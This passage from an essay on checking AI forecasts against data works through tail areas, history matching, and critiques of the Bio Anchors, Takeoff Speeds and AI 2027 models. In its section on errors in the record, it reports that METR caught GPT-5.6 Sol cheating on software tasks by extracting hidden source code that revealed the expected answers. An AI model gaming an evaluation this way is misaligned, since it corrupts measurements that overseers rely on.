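Their method splits the data into two parts. A minimal sufficient statistic, T, is the most compressed summary of the data that keeps all the information about the inputs. Evans and Moshonov prove that once T is known, the distribution of the remaining detail doesn't depend on the prior. The detail can therefore test the model, and only T is relevant to the prior. Their test is Box's tail area restricted to T:

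P( m(T_sim) ≤ m(T_obs) )

where m is the prior predictive density of T. In one example, the prior expects a success rate of about 20%. Nine successes in ten trials give a tail area of about 0.0001, a clear conflict, while one success in ten gives 0.74.

For n normal measurements with a known standard deviation σ, T is the average ȳ. If the prior for the true mean has centre μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the tail area is

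2 [ 1 − Φ( |ȳ − μ₀| / √(σ₀² + σ²/n) ) ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This suits the mixed version of the training-cost model, in which a long-run growth rate and the yearly deviations from it each have a log standard deviation of 0.30. Ten years that average 2.5x give a tail area of 0.56, so there's no conflict. How growth moved around its average has no bearing on the prior for the long-run rate, but it does test the equations. A run of fast years followed by a run of slow ones could produce a perfectly acceptable average and still show that deviations aren't independent from year to year. Evans and Moshonov would look at this before looking at the prior, since a verdict on the prior means little if no inputs fit.

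The two tests also behave differently as the record gets longer. Gelman and Shalizi argue that all models in social science are false and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. In contrast, *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) explains that the prior check's tail area converges to the prior probability of values whose prior density is no higher than that of the true value. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026), an application to particle physics, still uses the test and relies on the same result. With more years of data, the forecaster can locate the true growth rate within her prior more exactly, but she won't find a conflict if the rate lies near the middle.

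Applying the test to an AI forecast is harder. Many complex models have no useful minimal sufficient statistic, although *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) allows an approximate one, such as the best-fitting input values. That paper also points out that the result depends on which of several equivalent statistics the analyst picks. For example, the training-cost prior has a two-sided tail area of 0.67 when measured on log growth but 0.99 when measured on growth itself, because the lognormal density peaks at 2.51x, close to the observed value. The one-sided tail area is 0.33 either way, which is a good reason to prefer it for a single observable.

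The experimenter's stopping rule also affects the test, as it affects any simulation of data. Under a uniform prior on the success rate, Evans and Moshonov's formulas give a tail area of 1 for one success in 20 trials if the experimenter fixed the number of trials in advance, and 0.05 if she continued until the first success. Evans and Moshonov attribute the difference to the uniform prior, under which a success rate of zero is plausible, even though an experiment that waits for a success would then never end. A forecaster whose record is the date of a milestone, such as the first model to reach some score, is using the second design.

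### Ruling out inputs

History matching turns the comparison around. Instead of scoring the whole prior, the analyst looks for individual input settings whose results are clearly inconsistent with the data and discards them. Wang, Nott and colleagues (2016), in *Using history matching for prior choice*, list uses in oil reservoir, climate, galaxy and epidemic models. A common form of the implausibility measure is

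I(θ) = |y_obs − f(θ)| / √(V_error + V_discrepancy)

Here f(θ) is the model's output, V_error is the variance of the measurement error, and V_discrepancy is the variance of the error that would remain even at the best input values. If the model's output is random, its variance also goes under the square root. A typical rule is to discard any θ with I(θ) above 3.

Epoch AI's interval for cost growth implies a log measurement error of about 0.11. Suppose the forecaster allows another 0.10 because growth is never perfectly steady. The combined error is 0.15, and the rule discards growth rates below 1.6x and above 3.9x. This removes about a third of her prior probability, including every simulation that exceeded world output, because those needed growth of at least 5.5x a year. The tail area did not show this because it treats the record as one draw from the prior, not as a fairly precise measurement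 of the rate itself, as history matching does.

That argument assumes the past rate will continue, which a forecaster who expects growth to speed up will deny. It also depends on the discrepancy term, which someone must choose by judgment. Raising that term from 0.10 to 0.30 would let rates up to 6.5x survive. The rule doesn't rank the survivors, so the analyst should also report their total prior probability. If nothing survives, the equations are probably wrong.

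Wang and colleagues adapt the method to choosing a prior. An expert names some hypothetical results that a good prior should make surprising and others that it shouldn't. For a prior with settings λ, such as its centre and width, they compute Box's tail area for each result and add up the violations:

I(λ) = Σ max(0, p_implausible − α) + Σ max(0, α − p_plausible)

where α is the chosen cutoff. This puts limits and records on one scale. In the training-cost example, the forecaster might call a year-10 cost of $118 trillion implausible and $48 billion, the result of ten years at 2.5x, plausible. On the log scale the tail areas are 0.155 and 0.67. With α at 0.05, the total is 0.105, all of it from the limit. Narrowing the growth interval to roughly 1.8x to 5x would bring it to zero.

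Wang and colleagues admit that the cutoff is somewhat artificial and use it to guide a search rather than to make a yes-or-no decision. They also warn against hypothetical values that are more precise than the expert's knowledge.

### Errors in the record

So far the record has mostly counted as exact. If the simulations of a logged quantity have mean μ and standard deviation σ_sim, and the record has an independent error with standard deviation σ_obs, the distance to use is

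z = (log y_obs − μ) / √(σ_sim² + σ_obs²)

Adding the error of 0.11 in recorded cost growth raises the tail area only from 0.33 to 0.34 under the original prior, but from 0.09 to 0.15 with yearly draws. Measurement error matters most for precise forecasts, which are the ones a record could otherwise refute. If every cost estimate is too low by the same factor, the growth rate is still right, but if the bias changes over time, the growth rate is biased too.

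Some disagreements about a record aren't noise at all. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

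| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. It believed, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, which is a reason not to take the 270-hour figure literally.

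A forecaster's simulations for mid-2026 might have a median of 24 hours and a 90% range of 8 to 72 hours. Ignoring the error in each figure, her one-sided tail area is 0.13 against 11.3 hours, 0.05 against 71 hours and about 0.0001 against 270 hours. Whether her forecast passes, is borderline or fails therefore depends on the scoring rule. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of at least 24, which is a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months.

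The figures measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. She should decide what her time horizon means before she looks, use the figure that matches, and report the others alongside it. Discarding attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative, so it isn't a neutral choice. A symmetric error on the log scale would misrepresent the resulting interval badly, because the upper end is 160 times the estimate, while the estimate is less than six times the lower end.

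Even without cheating, the intervals are wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, has an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper bound on its ability. David Rein of METR warned readers to take the description "extremely noisy" literally. For a model near the top of a test's range, it may be more honest to record "at least c hours". The likelihood then uses the probability that y exceeds c instead of the density p(y_obs | θ).

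METR also changes its tasks. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a human eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A series that mixes results from the old and new suites may jump because the tasks changed. The suite may also be the wrong record for some forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research work are far shorter than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. If he's right, a model of how AI speeds up research could match METR's series and still misdescribe real research work.

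Algorithmic progress is even harder to estimate, because analysts infer it from a fitted model and never observe it directly. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.8x to 5.3x a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 200 over five years. The rate may also have changed since. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. The index measures capability at one company, so this doesn't translate directly into a rate of efficiency gain, but it gives reason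 to doubt that an estimate from older data still holds.

Estimates of effective compute are subject to all of this uncertainty. An error in the annual rate applies to every year, so it compounds as a persistent draw does. After five years, Ho and colleagues' interval makes the algorithmic part of the record uncertain by a factor of roughly ten in either direction at 90% confidence, compared with a factor of three for the training compute of a well-documented model. Forecasters can therefore use this record to detect only large errors in a forecast of effective compute.

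## Compute growth and algorithmic progress in the Bio Anchors and Takeoff Speeds models

Estimates of effective compute are rough but good enough to reveal a large error in two influential forecasts. Cotra's Bio Anchors report (2020) and Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model (2023) both put algorithmic progress at roughly 1.3x a year, while Epoch AI later estimated about 3x. Some evidence against the lower rate already existed when Cotra wrote, so her report is a good case for asking how much a prior predictive check could have helped.

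### From growth rates to a date

In Cotra's model, a transformative AI system (one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) becomes affordable in the first year t in which

S(t) × H(t) × A(t) ≥ R

Here S is the cost of the largest training run in dollars, H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, A is the gain from better algorithms since 2020, and R is the training compute the system would need with 2020 algorithms. The left side is effective compute. If it grows by a constant factor g each year from a starting value E₀, the wait in years is

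T = log(R / E₀) / log g

Scott Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6x a year closes it in 22 years, and growth of 10.7x a year closes it in 12. Raising the requirement R tenfold adds only about two years in the first case and one in the second. An error in the growth rate can therefore shift the forecast more than a fairly large error in R.

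For R, Cotra used a probability distribution that combined six hypotheses. The lowest has a median of 10²⁸ FLOP and assumes that training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. The highest, at 10⁴¹, assumes as much computation as all animal brains performed over evolution. The other four have medians between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ and use the size of the human brain or genome as a guide.

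Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, collected Cotra's growth inputs together with the passages that defend them:

- Spending on the largest run reaches $1 billion in 2025, which requires it to double about every six months. It then doubles about every two years, reaching $100 billion in 2040, and eventually levels off at 1% of the largest national economy.
- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys about 1.32x as much each year.
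- Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis.

Cotra also capped the total gain from algorithms, with caps ranging from 100x for the least demanding hypotheses to 100,000x for the evolution hypothesis. She reasoned that if a transformative system needs little compute to begin with, better algorithms have less room to reduce that amount.

Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, gives the report's result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

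Davidson kept the inequality but made progress depend on investment and on AI itself. In his model, each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency:

growth in A = (growth in research input)^1.25

Research input originally grew by 18% a year plus population growth, so A grew by roughly 1.25x a year. World output grew by 3% a year, the share of output spent on compute by 19%, and the share of that compute used for the largest training run by 55%. Together, these made physical compute grow by about 1.9x a year. The largest training run's share is capped at 10%, which it reaches around 2029, and physical compute then grows by about 25% a year.

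The model also tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI can "readily" perform. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* counts a task as readily performed if organisations could profitably adapt their work to AI within a year, and weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. His best guess is that full automation takes 10³⁶ effective FLOP and 20% automation takes a ten-thousandth of that. AI systems that can do research tasks speed up progress in algorithms and hardware. Once AI can do about 6% of tasks, investors notice its potential and raise spending faster. With Davidson's best guesses as inputs, the model reaches full automation around 2040.

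Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change these inputs and rerun the model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, base their compute requirement on Cotra's method, so agreement among the three is weak evidence that the requirement is right.

### What Cotra could check in 2020

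Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and stopped each one when it matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012 on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

In a hindcast over seven years, growth of 1.3x a year gives 1.3⁷, or about 6x. The recorded growth was 44x, or 1.7x a year. Cotra's halving times vary by hypothesis, but the fastest, two years, gives only 11x over the same period, and the slowest gives 4x.

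Cotra chose this gap deliberately and gave two reasons to expect slower progress on a transformative system than on ImageNet. First, researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but nobody has trained a transformative system, so any compute savings there have to come from work on other tasks. Second, such a system may need separate advances in vision, language and motor control before its total compute requirement halves.

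Cotra also had evidence that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months over 21 years, which again suggests fast progress. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano interpreted Grace's (2013) survey of six fields as consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra's range of 24 to 42 months overlaps with the slow end of his.

Cotra's halving times departed from the record available in 2020, but she gave reasons for the departure. Efficiency on ImageNet and efficiency in training a transformative system are different quantities, and comparing them requires an observation model. Cotra supplied an informal one when she lengthened the halving times. Hadshar estimates that she multiplied them by about 1.7, turning 14 months into 24 and 21 months into 36. Reversing that adjustment gives a simulated ImageNet gain of 16x to 64x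 over seven years, a range that includes the recorded 44x. This is a very weak pass, though, because Hadshar inferred the factor partly from the ImageNet figures.

The defence justifies the direction of the adjustment much better than its size. Cotra had no measurement of how much slower progress on a transformative system would be, and both her reasons favoured a slower rate. There was also a reason to adjust in the other direction, since matching a 2012 classifier is an easy target and researchers may already have made the obvious savings on it. Alexander reports that later research found apparent progress to be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones. Even for ImageNet, Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the halving time was nine months instead of 16.

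Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress, that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment, and that some readers might reasonably adjust the other way. Her clearer mistake was to enter a single rate per hypothesis despite this uncertainty.

Using the ImageNet rate wouldn't have made the forecast accurate either. Over five years, 1.3x a year compounds to 3.7x, the ImageNet rate to 15x, and Epoch AI's later rate of 3x a year to 243x. On a logarithmic scale, the ImageNet rate would have closed about a third of the gap between Cotra's rate and Epoch AI's. Cotra could have learned from the 2020 check that her rate was low compared with the best available measurement, but not how far it was below Epoch AI's later rate.

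### Comparing the models with later data

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer figures, and Alexander drew on that work to review both forecasts. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, and it actually grew 10.7x. Physical compute alone grew 3.6x a year, the rate they had assumed for the total, and algorithmic progress multiplied that by 3.0. Over five years the assumed rate compounds to about 600x and the recorded one to about 140,000x.

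Dividing the assumed 3.6x by 1.3x for algorithms leaves about 2.8x for physical compute. That is also too low, but algorithms account for about three-quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale. Alexander considers the spending and price forecasts quite good, and notes that both authors ignored the growing length of training runs.

Crox compares a recorded rate of 12x with an assumed rate of 2.5x, a wider gap than Alexander's. The two comparisons differ mainly in the assumed rate. Crox's 2.5x describes only Davidson's original settings, in which 1.9x for physical compute and roughly 1.25x for algorithms give about 2.4x, and slow hardware improvements add a little more. Alexander's assumed rate of 3.6x is a joint figure for Davidson and Cotra. The recorded rates are closer together. Both use about 3x for algorithms. For physical compute, Crox starts from Epoch AI's estimate that the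 compute of training runs grows 4x to 5x a year, while Alexander multiplies the growth in spending, price-performance and training time to get 3.6x.

Neither assumed rate matches what Cotra's inputs imply for 2020 to 2025. Spending in her model doubles every six months during that period, which is 4x growth a year. If the price of compute also halves every 2.5 years, physical compute grows 5.3x a year, and with 1.3x from algorithmic progress, effective compute grows 6.9x. After 2025, spending doubles only every two years, and growth in effective compute falls to about 2.4x a year. Alexander's 3.6x lies between these two rates.

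| Comparison | Assumed growth per year | Recorded growth per year | Assumed over five years | Recorded over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, both models | 3.6x | 10.7x | 600x | 140,000x |
| Crox, Davidson's settings | 2.5x | 12x | 100x | 250,000x |
| Cotra's inputs for 2020 to 2025 | 6.9x | 10.7x | 15,000x | 140,000x |

The last row changes the assessment of Bio Anchors because it shows Cotra's total for 2025 to be about nine times too low, whereas Alexander's averaged rate makes it more than 200 times too low. If five years of algorithmic progress are uncertain by a factor of ten either way, as Epoch AI's interval implies, the one-sided tail area for the total is about 0.06, a borderline value. For algorithms alone, the assumed gain is 65 times too low and the tail area is about 0.001. The total is closer because Cotra assumed physical compute would grow at least as fast as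 it did, which offset part of the error in algorithms.

Even at the slow end of Epoch AI's interval, algorithms improved by about 19x in five years, five times what Cotra assumed.

Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress also look too low. The two least demanding hypotheses allow a total gain of only 100x, which progress of 3x a year would reach in a little over four years. If algorithmic gains on language models carry over to transformative systems, a limit meant to hold until 2100 had already been exceeded by 2025. Cotra could reply that they don't carry over fully, as she argued about ImageNet.

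Data from 2020 to 2025 also can't test the assumption behind most of the model's wait until 2052, which is that spending growth would slow after the first few years. Covering twelve orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2052 takes average growth of 2.4x a year, the rate Cotra's inputs give after 2025.

### How the arrival date moved to 2030

Crox replaced the growth rates in Davidson's model with ones based on Epoch AI's data. For algorithms, he kept the returns of 1.25 and raised the growth in research input to 2.4x a year, so that algorithmic efficiency would grow about 3x a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). He also lowered the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, based on his estimate of what AI could already do.

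Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development tasks. He put their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, partly by guessing model sizes from prices. Davidson's best guess was that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5% leaves a little over five orders of magnitude, which gives the estimate of 2 × 10³² FLOP for full automation.

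Crox ran each change separately and then both together:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox attributes about half of the shift to the growth rates. That is roughly right if the growth rates are applied first, because they then account for a little over five of the eleven years. If the lower requirement is applied first, they account for only about three. Averaged over the two orders, the growth rates account for around 40% of the shift and the requirement for around 60%.

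The headline date of 2030 is even less directly tied to the model. Crox gives it as the mean of three scenarios he built in a spreadsheet, two of which allow growth to slow. Full automation arrives in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one and in 2035 in the conservative one.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, and concludes that correcting compute growth and algorithmic progress would have been enough to make Bio Anchors look prescient. But in Crox's intermediate results from Davidson's model, those two corrections alone bring the date only to late 2034, and the rest of the shift to 2030 depends on the estimate of 2.5%.

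Nobody has a good record to compare that estimate with. Crox cites METR tests in which 2024 AI systems matched people working for between half an hour and four hours, depending on the test, and interviews in which AI researchers disagreed about how soon automation would become significant. He says the figure is hard to ground in data and treats anything from 1% to 10% as reasonable. He also says a true value of 0.25% or 15% would change the predictions substantially. Davidson concedes in his *Takeoff speeds report* that most of its capability metrics are not straightforward to measure either.

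Still, Davidson's requirement can be checked roughly. In the model's code, automation begins at a millionth of the full requirement, or 10³⁰ effective FLOP at his best guess. By Crox's estimate, the systems of late 2024 were a thousand times below that starting point, so the original model implies that they couldn't readily perform any tasks. Zero was a fair approximation in 2023, when Davidson thought AI could not yet do even 1% of tasks. But anyone who believes that the systems of 2024 could do a few percent of research tasks has to reject either the requirement or the shape of the curve.

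The curve contains another prior that its author may not have intended. The code spaces the compute requirements for all levels of automation according to the distance between the 20% and 100% requirements. If a user decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute and leaves the 20% requirement unchanged, the requirement for 5% automation falls to about a twelfth of its former value, and the surge of investment at 6% automation arrives about two and a half years earlier. Few people would expect harder final tasks to make the first ones easier. A simulation would reveal this problem if it recorded the early levels of automation and not just the final date.

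### Single values leave no spread to check

The 10% and 80% dates for transformative AI in Bio Anchors are seven decades apart, but almost all of that spread comes from the distribution for R. Cotra entered the price halving time, the growth in spending and the rate of algorithmic progress as single values with no uncertainty, so under any one hypothesis every draw produces the same effective compute for 2025.

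Simulating the growth side of such a model gives one number per year. Any record that differs from that number has a tail area of zero, the 90% interval has no width, and the log predictive density is useless. Allowing for measurement error adds some spread, which is how the comparison above produced 0.001 for algorithms. But this only tests whether errors in the record could explain the gap. We can't tell from it whether the outcome should have surprised Cotra, because she never stated how far from 1.3x she thought the rate might be.

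Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made this criticism in a passage that Alexander quotes, calling the model overconfident because it treats price halving times and algorithmic efficiency as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". He also guessed, correctly, that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he was writing about two years after the report and had more data.

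Hobbhahn's criticism has two parts. Sampling the rate from a distribution with persistent draws would express uncertainty about its average, and letting the rate change over time would allow for a period of faster or slower progress.

To see how wide the distribution should have been, suppose Cotra had given the halving time for algorithms a lognormal prior with a median of 2.6 years, equivalent to 1.3x a year. If she had placed the ImageNet rate at the fast end of her 90% interval, progress of 3x a year or more would have had a probability of about one in 3,400. To place 3x a year at the fast end, she would have needed an interval from about eight months to 11 years, which implies a five-year gain of between 1.4x and 243x. That interval is extremely wide, but it may fairly describe what someone knows after very little research.

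Alexander suggests that distributions would also have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which could have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. The blogger Nostalgebraist had already observed that the complicated model depended on one or two inputs, and that its forecast for algorithms was based on a single paper about image classifiers. A formal analysis might have led Cotra to spend more time on algorithmic progress.

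Other people's forecast ranges show how much uncertainty the single values left out. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, about quantities close to three of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model and left R unchanged. The median forecasts were that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years, spending would double every 8.4 years, and the compute needed for ImageNet would halve every 1.6 years. With these inputs, the chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2050 fell from Cotra's 46% to about 20%.

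Hadshar then set all three inputs to the fast ends of their 90% intervals, which gave 32%, and to the slow ends, which gave 7%. The median date ranged from about 2065 to beyond 2100. If the inputs were independent, only one random draw in 8,000 would put all three at or beyond their fast ends, so random draws would give a narrower range. Hadshar's range is more accurate if the inputs move together.

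By the time Hadshar wrote, in 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute a dollar buys was already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2024. This was partly due to poor data. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures, and many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, so some of the prices they forecast for future years were higher than what buyers already paid. Because the superforecasters had stated a range, the error was visible within a year.

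## Task time horizons in the AI 2027 timelines model

Unlike Cotra, who used single values for her growth rates, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic gave distributions to most of the inputs in their timelines model, which accompanied the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon, which has a record going back to 2019, so anyone can run the model backwards and compare its output with that record. In June 2025, a pseudonymous blogger did this and found a mismatch. The main cause was a coding error, which had also hidden a mismatch elsewhere in the model.

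### The April 2025 model

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. Such a system can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, works 30 times faster, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per engineer. They built two models. The more complex one starts from a benchmark with an assumed ceiling and adds up estimated gaps in capability. The simpler one extrapolates the 80% time horizon, and each simulation goes like this:

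1. Start at 15 minutes, METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.
2. Draw the length of the first doubling, with a median of about 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.
3. Pick a growth curve. Later doublings take equally long (exponential), 10% less time each (superexponential) or 10% more time each (subexponential). Lifland's probabilities are 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic's are 50%, 40% and 10%.
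4. Draw the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median is 10 years of human work and Jurkovic's is 1.5 months.
5. Add a few months for making the system fast and cheap, subtract the lead that companies' internal systems have over public ones, and shorten the whole wait to account for AI systems helping with AI research.

With Lifland's inputs, the median arrival date was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

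The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between two trends in METR's data. The 80% time horizon had doubled about every 7.5 months since 2019, while the 50% horizon had doubled every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though the second estimate rests on few data points. Each simulation makes one draw for the doubling time, so a fast first doubling also speeds up all the later ones. The starting horizon and the 10% reduction are the same in every simulation.

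### Why the curve becomes infinite

Lifland and Jurkovic described the superexponential curve in words. The formula comes from titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a long blog post by a computational physicist. Call the first doubling time T₀ and the reduction α. The first doubling takes T₀, the next takes T₀(1 − α), the one after that T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The time t needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

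t = T₀ [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

and since the horizon after n doublings is H₀ × 2ⁿ,

H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.58. Because the exponent is negative, H(t) becomes infinite when the base reaches zero, at t = T₀/α. With T₀ at 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months, in January 2029, without accounting for AI speeding up research. The date doesn't depend on H₀ or on the horizon that a superhuman coder needs, so the curve will have passed both Lifland's 10 years and Jurkovic's 1.5 months by then.

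The formula is meaningless after that date. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number with a negative real part. This doesn't affect the simulations, because the code adds up doubling times until the horizon reaches its target and then stops.

The date when the time horizon becomes infinite is very sensitive to α. It is 90 months away if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, but only 30 months away if the reduction is 15%. α therefore needed a distribution more than most of the inputs that had one, and Lifland gave it one in a May 2025 update.

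### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The Reddit user mambo-12345 changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the distribution of arrival dates still peaked in mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they add more than 13 years to the wait, which is why the median moved so far. On the superexponential curve, they add very little time. With Jurkovic's target, the wait before any research speed-up grows from 29 months to just under 45. Most of the simulations in the peak are superexponential, so the peak stays where it was.

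Setting the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds is a stress test, which uses an absurd value to see whether the output responds as much as it should. It isn't strictly a prior predictive check, because the prior allows only a starting horizon of 15 minutes and would never produce that value, and because there is no recorded arrival date to compare with the result.

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, answered this test in its December 2025 *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The group treats the doubling time as depending on what AI systems can do, not on the date. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore shift the whole curve later, lengthening the first doubling so that a system with a 15-minute horizon still takes 4.5 months to double it.

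The answer is sound, and it changes the result greatly. Following the curve back to 15 nanoseconds gives a doubling time of about 16 years there, and the horizon then takes nearly 160 years to reach 15 minutes. The two versions of the test differ only in whether the first doubling time changes with the starting horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic's code treats these as separate inputs, so a user who changes one has to know to change the other. In May, Lifland had similarly advised users who lower the starting horizon to lower the probability of superexponential growth as well.

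Sliding the curve doesn't fix its behavior at long time horizons. A commenter on titotal's critique points out that, with median inputs, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, and the formula gives the same result. Computing power, data and staff would barely change in that time, and AI's contribution to research is a separate part of the model, so it's unclear what would cause the jump. The commenter suspects that some of the same progress is counted twice, in the superexponential curve and in the research speed-up. This seems a stronger objection than the nanosecond test because it uses the model's own inputs.

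Lifland's group gives two reasons for expecting such a curve. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans, so a system that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and no exponential reaches infinity in finite time. The group also thinks that long tasks draw on common skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that can do a 1,000-year task needs to learn little more to do a 2,000-year one. According to titotal, the original write-up left open whether horizons would ever become infinite, because METR grades absolute success and a system's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer.

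Even if both arguments are right, they only support a curve that steepens eventually, not a 10% reduction per doubling starting in 2025. Lifland later tested the 10% figure against his intuitions by estimating how hard various jumps would be, without looking at what his answers implied for α. His estimates for the jumps from 1 to 4 hours and from 1 to 4 weeks implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling, while those for the jumps from 1 to 4 weeks and from 1 to 4 years implied about 30%. By his own judgment, the original curve steepens too fast at short horizons and too slowly at long ones.

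### Running the curve backwards

For a backcast, the analyst puts negative times into the same formula. Two years before the start it gives

H(−24) = 15 minutes × (1 + 24/45)^−6.58 ≈ 54 seconds

and five years before the start it gives about 3 seconds. If we run METR's long-run doubling time of 7.5 months back from the same 15 minutes, we get 98 seconds and 3.5 seconds. The curve starts and ends close to the trend and sags below it in between.

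METR's 80% horizons for individual models, as titotal quotes them, were 2 seconds for GPT-3 (May 2020) and 8 seconds for GPT-3.5 (March 2022). The curve gives 4 and 18 seconds for those dates, about twice as long in both cases. A first doubling time of 3.8 months would match the GPT-3 value exactly, and 3.5 months would match the GPT-3.5 value. Both are well inside the prior, with one-sided tail areas of 0.37 and 0.30, but the two values share a single draw of the doubling time and so count as little more than one observation.

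The superexponential curve alone therefore passes, but the record is weak. METR measured the oldest systems mainly on a separate set of very short tasks, and Lifland's group doubts that GPT-3's 2-second horizon means anything. The group left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the graph it published with the scenario. As titotal objected, it's hard to see why an 8-second horizon would be meaningful if a 2-second one isn't.

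### Adding the research speed-up

The last step of the simulation changes this result. The code measures progress p in "2024-months", the amount of progress that a month of research produced in 2024. If a superhuman coder is p_f such months away, the speed of algorithmic research is

v(p) = m₀ (m_f / m₀)^(p/p_f)

where m₀ is the speed at the start, about 1.1, and m_f is the speed once superhuman coders exist, for which Jurkovic's median is 5.5 and Lifland's is 8.5. Algorithms and computing power each account for half of progress. AI doesn't speed up the growth of computing power in the model, so the overall pace is

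dp/dt = [v(p) + 1] / 2

This makes even the "exponential" curve superexponential in calendar time for future dates. For past dates, p becomes negative, v shrinks towards zero, and the overall pace falls towards half.

Using Jurkovic's median inputs, titotal ran these equations back to 2022 and found a pace of around 0.6, compared with a current factor of about 1.1. From this, titotal concluded that AI progress in the model is 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. But in the forecast's appendix, Jurkovic estimates that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. If such tools hardly helped researchers at the start of 2022, the speed-up since then can't be much larger than his estimate.

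titotal's figure understates the conflict, because Jurkovic's estimate covers only algorithms, while the 0.6 is an average that includes computing power. If the value for computing power is 1, the value for algorithms is only about 0.2. The model therefore implies that algorithmic research runs four or five times as fast in 2025 as in 2022.

According to titotal, the forecasters thought that setting the current value to 1.1 would make the model agree with Jurkovic's estimate, and didn't notice that the equation also determines every earlier value. To get 1.1 in 2025 and 1.0 in 2022 from the same equation, they would have had to lower the speed at the superhuman-coder stage to 1.17, which is hardly any speed-up.

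### Which part of the model was wrong

Lifland hadn't intended to use that equation. He meant the excess over 1 to grow exponentially, not the whole speed:

v(p) = 1 + (m₀ − 1) [(m_f − 1) / (m₀ − 1)]^(p/p_f)

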